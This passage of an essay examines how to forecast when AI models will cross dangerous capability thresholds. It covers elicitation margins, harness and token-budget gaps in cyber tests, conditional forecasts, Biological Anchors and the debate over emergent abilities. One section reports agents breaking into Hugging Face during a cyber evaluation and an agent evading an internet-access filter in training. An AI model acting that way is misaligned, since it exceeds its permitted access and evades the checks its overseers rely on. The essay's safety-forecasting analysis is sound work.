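Astra's best scores were 62.7% with the first harness and 99.9% with the second. The gap between harnesses was about 36 percentage points at maximum effort and 80 at low effort, so no fixed number of points would work as a margin for this test. The higher score cost about $19,000 to produce, and the lower one about $26,000. Because scores cannot exceed 100%, the gap might have been larger on harder games.

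OpenAI had found the same problem with an earlier model a few weeks before. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the record grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the record, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in high scores for its models, but ARC Prize's own runs of Astra support the same conclusion. OpenAI already used these settings in its products, so a margin for known enhancements could have covered the ability that the official harness missed in Sol.

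ARC Prize reports scores from both harnesses because they serve different purposes. The shared harness allows a fair comparison between developers. The score with the developer's own features is more relevant to forecasting when a model becomes dangerous, because a skilled user would have those features too.

Mixing scores from different harnesses can mislead a forecaster as badly as leaving out the margin. *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, an article from the technology news site TNW, traces a widely repeated comparison of Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which TNW had also printed. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, and Astra's came from a different one. Of the 92 points between them, 55 separate the models on the Standard harness, and the other 37 come from changing Astra's harness and effort setting. A trend line through both scores would count those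 37 points as progress between models.

### Larger budgets in cyber tests

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of games, so a gap there does not establish how large the gap is for a dangerous ability. The most direct evidence comes from cyber tests in which evaluators varied how many tokens a model may use (tokens are the pieces of text it reads and writes). In March 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which reports on tests it ran alongside the security company Irregular. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when it raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens. An average run at the higher limit cost about $10, which an attacker could easily afford.

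AISI found that each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. In its illustrative example, a model solves 5% of tasks with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 points per doubling. At that rate, it would solve 48% with 500 million. An evaluator could set a margin by estimating an attacker's token budget and extending the trend to that point. But the gains may shrink at larger budgets. In *When Agents Slow Down* (2026), four agent systems kept improving on four benchmarks as their budgets rose from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. Past a certain point, however, each tenfold increase brought a smaller gain, and several separate attempts became a better use of tokens than one long one.

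The gap between tested and actual ability seems to be larger for newer models. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, compared up to twelve models on seven benchmarks, two of them cyber tests, and found that newer models made better use of large amounts of inference compute. A test with a fixed compute limit can therefore understate the abilities of each new generation by more than the last. AISI allows 100 million tokens in its simulated attacks on computer networks, and found that the performance of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was still improving at that limit.

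Larger budgets do not always improve performance. One model in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) hit its limit of 2.5 million tokens on 81% of the tasks it failed in Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. Yet doubling the limit made almost no difference, probably because the model was using its tokens unproductively. In *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), higher spending raised success on Cybench but did not meaningfully improve performance on a defensive task. On the medical benchmark HealthBench, every model stopped improving within the standard budget, according to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*. AISI's explanation is that extra computing helps most where a model can check its own work, such as by testing whether an attack succeeds. If so, the margin for larger budgets should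 be smaller in biology than in cyber, because a model usually cannot find out from a conversation whether a laboratory procedure has worked.

### From a margin to months

A score in percentage points does not convert directly into time, but a time horizon does. METR (2024) built an early version of such a measure into an example evaluation protocol. The evaluator measures the horizon, raises it to allow for further elicitation, and compares the result with the threshold. In terms of the horizon's doubling time,

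months gained = log₂(horizon with full elicitation ÷ measured horizon) × doubling time.

*Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* reports that the 50% horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when researchers gave it 10 million tokens to retry the tasks it had failed. That is 1.76 doublings, or ten months of progress at the 5.7-month doubling time the paper gives for models released since 2024. Part of the gain may be luck, because the model retried the tasks it had failed but did not have to repeat those it had solved.

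In the invented example, a margin of one doubling leaves two doublings to the threshold instead of three, so the forecast falls from twelve months to eight. The safeguards take nine months, so they will be a month late even if the developer begins today. The forecast is sensitive to the size of the margin, since half a doubling gives ten months and two doublings give four.

A margin stated in months goes out of date when progress speeds up. In November 2025, AISI estimated that cyber horizons were doubling every eight months, but by February 2026 it had lowered its estimate for the 80% horizon to 4.7 months. A margin of one doubling therefore equalled eight months under the first estimate but only 4.7 under the second.

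AISI measured the second of these trends with a fixed limit of 2.5 million tokens, which keeps the models comparable. But if the gap is larger for newer models, the measured trend is also too slow. Suppose that in the invented example the gap widens by a quarter of a doubling each time the measured horizon doubles. The horizon with full elicitation then doubles every 3.2 months instead of every four, so the two remaining doublings take 6.4 months instead of the eight that a developer adding a constant margin would expect.

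### Correcting for the same error twice

Correcting for past errors alone cut the invented forecast from twelve months to nine, and the margin alone cuts it from twelve to eight. A developer that applies both would multiply eight months by 0.75 and expect the crossing in six. But past forecasts may have been late partly because tests understated the abilities of the models of the time. If so, the developer would be correcting for that understatement twice.

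MATH is one of the tests that surprised forecasters, and a bias estimated from those missed forecasts probably includes some gains from better use of existing models. Davidson and colleagues recount that a fine-tuned model called Minerva outperformed a model with 67 times as many parameters on MATH.

To separate the two corrections, the developer can re-test its old models with the best tools and budgets available when it made the old forecasts. The gap between the original and new results is the margin each forecast should have included. The developer then recalculates each forecast with that margin and compares it with the outcome. Any lateness that remains has some other cause, and the developer should adjust its new forecast only for that part.

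Suppose that re-testing shows the models behind the developer's three invented past forecasts were each one doubling better than their scores, and that doublings also took four months then. The forecasts of 20, 12 and 16 months should have been 16, 8 and 12. The crossings came in 12, 9 and 15 months, so the ratios of actual to forecast time become 0.75, 1.13 and 1.25, which average 1.02 on the logarithmic scale. Almost no bias remains, so the developer should use the margin alone and expect the crossing in about eight months. But if the old models were only half a doubling better than their scores, the average ratio is 0.86, and the new forecast becomes 6.9 months.

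The two corrections do not overlap if the developer forecast when a model would reach a certain score with 2.5 million tokens, later checked the forecast against scores obtained under the same limit, and the gap stayed constant. The gap then lowered the scores used to make the forecast and the scores used to check it by the same amount, so it did not make the forecast late. The bias in that record then has other causes, and the developer should apply both corrections and expect the crossing in six months.

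A threshold can already include a margin. Davidson and colleagues note that in 2023 Anthropic counted a task as passed if the model succeeded in 10% of attempts, and an evaluation threshold as met if the model passed half of the tasks. Anthropic chose these low pass marks to leave room for later improvements. A forecaster who predicts when a model will reach such a mark and also adds a margin to its score allows for the same improvements twice.

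### What a margin cannot cover

Evaluators can estimate a margin only for enhancements they know about. A test team can imitate a group of attackers, and *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) recommends giving the team extra advantages when it tests safeguards, because real attackers may put in more effort. But no team can stand in for the whole machine learning research community and the methods it may develop, as Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* points out. *Forecasting future gains due to post training enhancements*, by Eli and Joel, tried to predict the gains from such methods, measured in equivalent compute, but warned that the work contained a lot of guesswork. Error from methods that nobody has invented yet is irreducible on the day of the forecast.

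Even a known enhancement, such as running a model for longer, can help later models much more than earlier ones. METR's 2024 agents stopped improving by the time they had used 500,000 tokens, so an evaluator would have concluded that no margin was needed for larger token budgets. By late 2025, AISI and Irregular had found that recent models could productively use budgets 10 to 50 times larger than typical tests allowed.

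Supporters of margins reply that a margin can be revised. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers' policies, calls for new tests whenever a model has at least four times the effective compute (computing power adjusted for better training methods) of the last one tested. It also calls for tests at least every six months to catch improvements in how people use existing models. METR's guidelines add two ways to check whether a margin is large enough. Another team tries to beat the first team's result, and the evaluators later compare the model's actual performance with their projection. By that test, a margin that allowed for GPT-5.6 Sol's ARC-AGI-3 score to double would have been too small.

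Re-testing works best while the developer controls the model. According to *When does capability elicitation bound risk*, the developer can notice a dangerous improvement and respond as long as it keeps the model secure on its own servers. If the developer has published the model or someone has stolen it, a new test may show that the margin was too small, but the developer can no longer withdraw it.

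A new estimate can also come too late. In the invented example, suppose the developer trusts the plain forecast of twelve months and uses its three months of slack before starting to build safeguards. A re-test in month six shows a gap of one doubling, which moves the crossing from month twelve to month eight. The developer then has two months until the crossing but needs six more to finish the safeguards.

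## The case for forecasting under stated compute, investment and policy conditions

The hypothetical developer's twelve-month forecast assumes that the time horizon keeps doubling every four months. That will probably happen only if AI companies keep buying computing power and training new models at about today's rate. Analysts who build forecasts from inputs argue that uncertainty about compute, investment and policy accounts for much of the spread in predicted crossing dates, so they prefer conditional forecasts, which include explicit assumptions about all three.

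### Splitting the spread by scenario

The developer could apply the plain forecast, with no correction for past errors and no elicitation margin, to three scenarios. Under current investment, the crossing comes after twelve months on average. If investment grows more slowly and each doubling takes six months, it comes after eighteen months. It also comes after eighteen months if every leading developer stops training for six months and then resumes as before.

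The standard deviation of four months used earlier can serve as the spread under current investment. Under slower growth, each doubling takes 50% longer, so the spread rises to six months. A pause of known length delays the date without adding to the spread. The probabilities, like the other figures, are invented.

| Scenario | Probability | Average wait | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current investment | 50% | 12 months | 4 months |
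| Slower growth | 30% | 18 months | 6 months |
| Six-month training pause | 20% | 18 months | 4 months |

Write T for the crossing date and C for the scenario. The law of total variance splits the overall spread into two terms:

Var(T) = E[Var(T | C)] + Var(E[T | C]).

The first term is the average variance within a scenario, which is 0.5 × 16 + 0.3 × 36 + 0.2 × 16 = 22. The second is the variance between the scenarios' average waits, which is 9 because each lies three months above or below the overall average of fifteen. The total is 31, which gives a standard deviation of about 5.6 months.

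The first term is the uncertainty that would remain even if a planner knew which scenario was coming. The second term, 9, shrinks as budgets, chip orders and laws become known. A forecaster who makes three conditional forecasts isn't responsible for the 9, but the developer still faces the full 31. Unless the developer could have found out which scenario was coming, the 9 is part of the irreducible error on the day of the forecast.

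The overall average can also mislead. An average wait of fifteen months leaves six months of slack after the nine needed to build safeguards, but the most likely scenario leaves only three. If waits are normally distributed within each scenario, the chance of a crossing before the safeguards are ready is about 14% overall and 23% under current investment. A developer that learns investment is continuing at its current rate should therefore be more worried.

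In this example, the conditions account for only 29% of the variance, but they account for more at longer range. For a threshold nine doublings away, the same scenarios give average waits of 36, 54 and 42 months. If the lengths of doublings vary independently, the variance within scenarios averages 66 and the variance between them is 61, or 48% of the total. The case for conditional forecasts is therefore stronger three years ahead than one year ahead.

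### From compute growth to a date

A forecast conditional on compute needs a rule that turns a change in compute into a change in date. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, derive one. They treat the time horizon as a function of effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by a factor for the quality of training methods. That factor improves as developers spend compute on experiments, and in the long run its growth rate is proportional to the growth rate of experimental compute. Both the time horizon and OpenAI's research compute grew at roughly constant rates up to 2025. Under these assumptions,

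future horizon growth = past horizon growth × (future compute growth ÷ past compute growth),

with each growth rate measured on a logarithmic scale. If compute growth halves, the doubling time doubles. A rise in the doubling time from four months to six, as in the invented slower-growth scenario, means that compute grows two-thirds as fast as before. If it had been quadrupling every year, it would now grow about 2.5-fold.

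Whitfill and colleagues checked part of this rule on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share training methods but differ in compute. After they allowed for differences between families and benchmarks, a single slope explained 91% of the remaining variation in time horizon, or 95% when they adjusted for models trained with an inefficient balance of data and size. However, they estimated many of the time horizons from benchmark scores and saw some levelling off among the largest models, and they do not consider the evidence decisive.

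They then applied the rule to OpenAI's spending projections, under which compute growth slows from about 2028. Models reach a 50% time horizon of one month in 2033, compared with 2029 if the trend continues. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the wait falls in the period of slower growth. Two forecasters with the same view of the technology could therefore differ by years because they assumed different budgets.

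These dates assume that the seven-month doubling time of 2019–2025 continues, but evaluators have since measured shorter doubling times. Whether higher spending explains the change in 2026 is a separate question. The rule also assumes that compute, rather than labour, limits research. If AI systems could greatly speed up research without more compute, a slowdown in chip purchases would delay the crossing much less.

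A condition on compute also has to specify what happens to training methods. *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a paper from MIT FutureTech, finds that most of the past decade's efficiency gains in pre-training came from innovations that help more as training compute grows. Slower growth in compute would then slow the gains from better methods too. Suppose compute quadruples each year and better methods triple its effect, so effective compute grows twelvefold a year. If compute only doubles each year and methods keep improving as before, the hypothetical threshold crossing moves from twelve months to almost seventeen. If progress in methods slows in proportion to compute growth, it moves to twenty-four.

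### What Biological Anchors got right and wrong

The best-known forecast built from inputs is Ajeya Cotra's Biological Anchors report on transformative AI, written at Open Philanthropy in 2020. She pictured transformative AI as able to do almost everything that remote workers do. She estimated the compute needed to train such a system with 2020 methods, using comparisons with biology such as the computing capacity of the human brain. As *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* explains, she combined this with forecasts of hardware prices, willingness to spend and algorithmic efficiency to estimate when developers could obtain enough compute. Her median date was around 2050.

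Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compares Cotra's inputs with later data from Epoch AI. She came close on spending and on the price of computing, so she largely foresaw the boom in data centres. She did not account for training runs getting longer. Her largest error was on algorithmic progress, which she expected to make training 30% more efficient each year. The actual figure was about 200%, or a tripling.

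Cotra relied mainly on one study of image classifiers, in which the compute needed to reach a fixed score had halved every 16 months, an improvement of 68% a year. She assumed even slower progress for transformative AI because researchers can't optimise for it directly, as they can for a simple benchmark. On a logarithmic scale, this adjustment accounts for almost a third of her shortfall. The rest came from relying on the study, because methods improve much faster on hard tasks at the frontier than on an old image test. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three recent estimates for language models, with halving times of six to eight months.

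Some of this error was correctable in 2020. Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model, and a wider range for it would have included faster rates. But the later estimate of about 200% was based on data from models that nobody had trained by then.

Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy built on her approach. He estimated that AI able to perform all cognitive tasks would need 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to perform 20% of them, and he assumed that AI would speed up research along the way. In 2025, John Crox ran Davidson's model with newer inputs. His *Takeoff speeds update* gives these dates for AI that could automate the whole economy.

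| Change to Davidson's model | Date of full automation |
|---|---|
| None | About 2040 |
| Effective compute grows about 12-fold a year instead of 2.5-fold | Late 2034 |
| Full automation needs about 5,000 times less effective compute | 2032 |
| Both changes | Late 2028 |

Each change moves the date by more than five years, but the effects overlap. When effective compute grows 2.5-fold a year, a 5,000-fold reduction in the requirement brings the date forward by about nine years, by simple division. When it grows twelvefold a year, the same reduction brings the date forward by less than three and a half years. An error in the requirement therefore shifts the date more when growth is slow.

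Forecasters can check growth in compute and efficiency against data, but they cannot yet check the requirement. Crox derived his lower figure by judging that 2024 AI systems could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks, with a plausible range of 1% to 10%. The table therefore shows only how sensitive the forecast is to its inputs.

Critics disagree about this part of Cotra's work. Astral Codex Ten finds her biological comparisons roughly consistent with how far AI has come and how far it still seems to have to go. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* argues that estimating the required compute was the hard part of the problem and that she got it seriously wrong. Cotra's own revision gives some support to the criticism. The first reason *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022) gives for moving her median to around 2040 is that she had lowered the bar for transformative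 AI, because she had come to think that automating most AI research would be enough. A forecast conditional on investment would not have captured that change.

Thresholds for dangerous capabilities do not specify the compute needed to reach them, so forecasters have to estimate it. The original AI Futures Model, described in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), used coding time horizons to set the effective compute needed for an AI that could replace a company's software engineers. This bases the estimate on measurements of AI models instead of brains, though the choice of time horizon is still a judgement.

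Investment can be hard to predict. In December 2024, Cotra made forecasts for 2025 covering benchmarks, risk categories, revenue and public attention. Reviewing them on the blog Planned Obsolescence, she found that she had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmark scores and had greatly underestimated AI companies' revenue. One year's forecasts are weak evidence, but revenue helps to pay for compute, so an error in forecasting revenue can lead to errors in forecasting when later capability thresholds will be crossed.

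### Predicting particular abilities from compute

Some developers may prefer to forecast the amount of compute at which a model will cross a dangerous threshold, without predicting the date. METR's template for developers' policies calls for such forecasts. Before training a larger model, the developer would have to make a written case that the model will not cross such a threshold without the necessary safeguards, and a third party would review it. The method relies on scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to small models and extended to larger ones.

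Scaling laws work best for pre-training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. A common formula is

loss = ε + ζ ÷ pᶥ + η ÷ dᵏ,

where p is the number of parameters, d is the amount of training data, and the other symbols are constants fitted to past runs. As the model and its data grow, the loss falls towards the floor ε. But no developer sets a capability threshold in terms of loss, so the forecaster needs a second step from loss to a particular ability.

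Predicting a model's task performance from its loss often fails. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18, or 39%. On the others, performance was too noisy to predict, showed no trend, got worse with scale, rose and fell, or improved in a way that was hard to extrapolate, including the jumps that some researchers consider unforecastable. The pattern could also change with the experimental set-up. Scores on a test of common-sense questions rose and fell as loss improved in one study but followed a clean trend in another, which differed in details such as the number of answer choices.

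The tasks were standard benchmarks, so the 39% figure is not an estimate for cyberattacks or biology. Lourie, Hu and Cho drew on two studies that may share unknown biases, and they think better methods might make the predictions more reliable.

*Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up led by the same researcher, improves the first step. It shows that scaling laws for loss hold even for models of 4 million parameters, if researchers tune the models thoroughly. No usable law appeared when the team tried 4 or 16 combinations of training settings at each model size, but the law was visible with 64 and accurate with 256. The team fitted it to models of up to 34 million parameters and tested it on one of 268 million.

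Extrapolating further was much less reliable. Laws fitted to separate samples of 128 runs agreed near the data but gave very different values for the floor ε, which eventually dominates the prediction. When the researchers compared two model designs, which one was projected to perform better at very large scale depended on whether they assumed that both had the same floor.

The second step is also more reliable in the narrow case where models share the same pre-training data. Earlier work that the 2026 paper cites found that such models have similar abilities at the same loss, even if their size and design differ. This relationship does not hold when the data changes. A developer comparing two sizes of one model family may therefore learn a good deal from loss, and more than an outsider comparing rival companies' models, each trained on different data. Even with the same data, the relationship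 does not show at which loss a dangerous ability will appear.

### When the condition fails

A twelve-month forecast that assumes current investment is neither right nor wrong if developers pause training. Vague conditions make a forecast even harder to judge, because the forecaster can blame almost any miss on a departure from normal progress. Cotra's 2020 report did not model events that might halt AI research. A reader commenting on *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* objects that if regulation delayed AI by twenty years, such forecasts would have left out one of the most important factors, but accepts that forecasters who state the condition at the outset mislead nobody.

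Even clear conditions use up evidence. If each has a 50% chance of holding, a record of ten scored forecasts takes about twenty attempts.

Supporters can reply that a forecaster should publish a rule for turning inputs into a forecast, instead of a single conditional date. Whitfill and colleagues offer a web tool that turns any path of compute into a path for the time horizon. Once the actual compute is known, anyone can enter it and compare the tool's forecast with what happened. Crox did much the same when he reran Davidson's model with newer inputs. The forecaster should name the source of the input data in advance, so that critics and defenders can't choose whichever estimate suits them. Forecasters should also give each scenario a probability and have those probabilities scored separately, because someone could predict AI capabilities well under every scenario and still lead planners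 to expect the wrong scenario.

### Observing a slowdown and imposing one

A forecast for a world where compute growth happens to slow may be wrong if a government slows it. For example, investors might cut spending because new models disappoint them. Compute and capabilities would then both grow slowly, partly because research was going badly. But if a government capped compute while research was going well, capabilities might improve faster than that pattern suggests.

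Whitfill and colleagues present their rule as causal, but their historical evidence is mostly that two quantities rose steadily together. The comparison within model families is better evidence for the effect of training compute, because developers chose to train models of different sizes with the same methods. But the comparison cannot show how those methods would change if a government also restricted compute for experiments.

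An appendix to their paper allows a rough estimate of the difference, because it treats progress in methods as dependent on research labour as well as experimental compute. Suppose that labour and compute count equally in this progress, and that better methods have contributed as much to past growth as training compute. If an investment slump halves the growth of both compute and labour, horizon growth also halves, and the invented crossing moves from twelve months to twenty-four. If a government halves only compute growth and labour keeps growing as before, horizon growth falls by three-eighths, and the crossing comes after about nineteen months. A planner who used the twenty-four-month figure to judge the government's policy would overestimate the delay by almost five months.

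The remedy is to state what causes the condition and to forecast a slump in investment and a cap on compute separately. Forecasters can also look for cases in which compute changed for reasons unrelated to research progress, such as a factory accident or a power shortage. Until there are enough such cases, estimates of a policy's effects will depend heavily on the model's assumptions.

### When dangerous abilities cause the pause

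In the invented example, a pause is an outside event that adds six months. In 2026, pauses happened because of what the models did. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber evaluation. OpenAI then imposed a two-week pause on reinforcement learning intended for deployment and, according to *Path to Astra*, kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August.

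OpenAI paused training again in September. Press Trust of India (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, reported that on 20 September an agent in a training run had evaded a filter on internet access. OpenAI said it would pause all other training of its most capable models, along with evaluations and other uses that gave them access to tools. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. On either account, the models' behaviour interrupted training, so the condition for a forecast that assumed steady training no longer held.

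The September pause came after OpenAI had designated Astra as Critical for cybersecurity, so it could not have delayed that crossing, though it may delay later crossings. If developers in the invented pause scenario also stop only once a model has crossed the threshold, the crossing comes after twelve months instead of eighteen, and the average over all three scenarios falls from fifteen months to 13.8. A pause can also be a sign of fast progress. If developers stop before the threshold, but only when doublings take three months, the crossing comes after fifteen months despite the six-month pause.

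The effect of a pause also depends on which companies stop. The threshold counts as crossed when any company's model crosses it, so a pause at one company may have no effect if a rival is equally close.

The forecaster can respond by including the pause in the model. Under METR's template, for example, a developer halts frontier development if it cannot confirm adequate security within four weeks of starting its capability evaluation. With such a rule, a forecaster can simulate ability rising, a test detecting it, training stopping and work resuming. Davidson's model already includes the opposite feedback, in which investment surges once AI can automate a noticeable share of work. But each added link requires another judgement, and companies can change their rules or interpret them differently under pressure.

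For forecasts a few months ahead, it is simpler to condition on facts that new test results cannot quickly change, such as the number of chips already installed. Forecasters then have to estimate the chance of a pause separately. The developer is usually best placed to do this because it sees the test results first and decides whether to pause.

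## The case that some capability surprises cannot be forecast

Corrections for past errors, elicitation margins and conditional forecasts all rely on existing models and trends as evidence about later ones. Some philosophers and AI researchers argue that for certain abilities no such evidence exists when the forecast is made, so part of the error is irreducible. Reaching a threshold may depend on a method that nobody has discovered. An ability may appear abruptly while average performance rises smoothly. Whether a training run produces the ability at all may depend on chance, and AI may speed up its own development by an unknown amount.

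### Methods that nobody has discovered

The philosopher Karl Popper gave the oldest version of this argument in the 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*, a book against the idea that history follows laws that let people predict its course. He argued that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history, and that nobody can predict today what people will discover only tomorrow. Anyone who could state a future discovery in full would already have made it. So nobody can predict the parts of history that depend on such discoveries. Popper accepted that some social forecasts are possible, such as economists' predictions of what would happen under given conditions. Conditional forecasts of AI try to make the same kind of prediction.

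Popper's argument applies more strongly to the content of a discovery than to its date. A forecaster can expect researchers to find better training methods without knowing what those methods will be. Efficiency gains in training have followed a measurable trend, even though nobody could have described, years in advance, most of the methods that produced them.

Such trends are steadiest when many small discoveries contribute to them. If useful improvements arrive independently at an average rate of twenty a year, the number in any one year typically varies by about 22%. But if a threshold depends on one particular discovery, of a kind that arrives at random about once a year, the wait has a standard deviation of twelve months, three times the four months in the invented example. Popper's argument therefore matters most to forecasters who believe current methods cannot reach the threshold.

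Some researchers also try to predict part of the content. *Explainable Forecasting of Scientific Breakthroughs from Concept Network Dynamics* (2026) treats one kind of breakthrough as the first meaningful combination of previously unconnected ideas, and predicts which pairs of concepts researchers will link next. Given one pair that later formed a link and one that did not, its model ranks the first higher about 95% to 97% of the time in three fields of technology and biomedicine. This only partly answers Popper, because a model can rank a pair only if both concepts already exist, and predicting that researchers will combine two ideas does not show what the combination will make possible.

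### Smooth averages and abrupt abilities

Surprises can also occur without any new method. Pre-training loss falls along a smooth curve as models grow, but *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, a 2022 Anthropic paper by Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, showed that particular abilities need not follow that curve. Versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters added three-digit numbers correctly less than 1% of the time. A version with 13 billion parameters was correct 8% of the time, and the largest, with 175 billion, 80%. DeepMind's Gopher models with fewer than 6 billion parameters all scored below 30% on MMLU, close to the 25% expected from guessing, but the 280-billion-parameter model scored 60%.

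Ganguli and colleagues compare this with the weather, where a seasonal average is easier to predict than a particular day. Any single task is a tiny part of everything a model does, so performance on it can change quickly while the average hardly moves. They warn that harmful abilities could appear the same way. Later that year, *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) gave the phenomenon its standard definition and listed 137 examples. An ability is emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so nobody could predict it by extrapolating the smaller models' performance.

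### Jumps that come from the scoring

Three researchers at Stanford replied that the scoring method creates many of these jumps. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, start from a model that gets each token of an answer right with probability p. If an answer has L tokens, all of them must be right, and errors are independent, then

accuracy ≈ pᴸ.

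Suppose p, the chance that a model gets each token right, rises from 50% to 80% and then 95% as models grow. The average number of wrong tokens in a five-token answer falls gradually, from 2.5 to 1 to 0.25, but the share of perfect answers appears to leap from 3% to 33% to 77%. A small test exaggerates the effect. With 20 questions, the weakest model would score zero about half the time, and an observer might conclude that it lacked the ability entirely. Wide gaps between model sizes also exaggerate the effect. The largest GPT-3 model, for example, had thirteen times as many parameters as the next largest.

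Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether apparent leaps in ability depend on how performance is measured, using GPT-3 models doing multiplication and addition. When they counted wrong tokens instead of fully correct answers, performance improved smoothly with model size. When they kept the strict scoring but added more test questions, even the smaller models did better than chance. They also examined the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, and found that over 92% appeared under one of two all-or-nothing scores. By choosing suitably strict scores, they also produced apparent leaps in image models, where nobody had reported any.

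They wrote that some claimed emergent abilities appear to be mirages, but that others might be genuine.

An all-or-nothing score may be the right one for a capability threshold, because an attacker who completes 49 of the 50 steps needed to break into a network has still failed. If the steps are independent and each must succeed the first time, a model that is 95% reliable on each step completes the attack 8% of the time. At 98% reliability it succeeds 36% of the time, and at 99% it succeeds 61% of the time. Victims would experience this increase as a sudden new danger, but an evaluator who had measured the individual steps could have predicted it, so this part of the surprise is correctable.

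However, the calculation works only if the evaluator knows the steps. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that their formula treats errors as independent when real errors are not. A model that detects a failed step can also try again, and an attacker may find a route with fewer steps than the evaluator assumed.

### What later work left standing

Some jumps remain even when scoring is gradual. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025), a survey of the dispute, points out that Wei and colleagues had already found a few, including one in modular arithmetic. It also questions whether counting wrong tokens is a good measure of arithmetic. A model that answers 2,724 when the sum is 9,724 may have only one token wrong, but it is off by 7,000.

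The survey describes two later experiments that provide evidence that some jumps are real. Du and colleagues trained models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and scored them on MMLU and a Chinese exam by the probability they gave to the right answer. The jumps persisted under this scoring, and appeared once a model's pre-training loss fell below a certain level. Gu and colleagues mixed invented biographies into a large body of web text. The model began to learn the biographies only when their share of the mixture passed a critical level. Below that level, it memorised almost none of them, even after seeing each fact thousands of times. The change showed in the model's loss, so strict scoring could not have caused it.

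By contrast, Sun and Wang examined the scores of thousands of public models on twelve benchmarks and found no sharp transition on any benchmark. However, the models differed in their training data and methods, so an average over all of them could hide a jump within one model family.

Gu and colleagues' result also separates abruptness from unpredictability, which the word "emergent" combines. The transition was abrupt, but the minimum frequency at which a fact must appear in the training data for a model to learn it fell along a regular curve as model size increased. A forecaster who knew the curve could predict which facts a larger model would learn. An ability that appears abruptly can therefore be forecast if someone has found the quantity that governs it.

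Researchers have found such quantities in some small models. In the single-author preprint *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) looked for internal warning signs of a known ability during training. Once the warning sign appeared, Howe predicted when the ability would follow, to within a 300-step interval. The ability appeared inside the predicted interval in all 15 held-out runs, although 15 successes are compatible with a true success rate as low as 78%. Howe also checked for false alarms on 33 models built to be unable to acquire the ability. The method requires the researcher to name the ability beforehand and to know what precedes it inside the model, and Howe does not claim that it works on frontier models.

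Other methods can forecast further ahead, but their range is still limited. Snell and colleagues fine-tuned small models on a task and used the results to predict when larger models would manage it without fine-tuning. Their predictions extended to models up to four times the scale. If scale here means training compute, and compute grows fourfold a year, the method gives about a year's notice. That would cover the nine months needed for safeguards in the invented example, but only for an ability that someone had thought to test. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that researchers still disagree about how unpredictable leaps in capability are, and cannot yet tell whether new methods will make them easier to forecast.

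### Chance within training

Most studies of emergence train one model of each size. But two models with the same design and data can differ because of the random seed, a number that sets the starting values of a model's parameters and often the order of its training data. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) asked whether apparent jumps in capability as models grow might come partly from the seed.

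In one experiment, researchers trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits, using 200 random seeds for each model size. At many sizes the results formed two clusters, one of runs that had learned to handle longer numbers and one of runs that had failed. Someone who trained a single model at each size might therefore see a sudden jump or a steady rise, depending on the seeds. Across all the runs, the share that succeeded mostly rose gradually with size, while the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success.

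The models still needed a minimum size. No single-layer model could handle the longer numbers, however wide it was. Some runs first succeeded at three layers, though most runs of that size still failed. The two clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues scored answers with a continuous measure of error instead of requiring exact matches, so the scoring method did not create them.

Their test on real language models was more limited because training one from scratch hundreds of times costs too much. They took Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, replaced the final attention layer and output layer with random values, and trained each model further on a mixture of news and MMLU questions. They repeated this with 80 seeds for each mixture. When MMLU questions made up 10% of the data, the smaller model's runs split into two groups. One group scored near zero because the model had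 not learned to answer in the multiple-choice format, and the other scored about 25% or more. The larger model scored roughly at the level of guessing or better with every seed. Most of this variation came from whether a damaged model relearned an answer format, which is very different from gaining a dangerous ability.

### Does chance matter at frontier scale?

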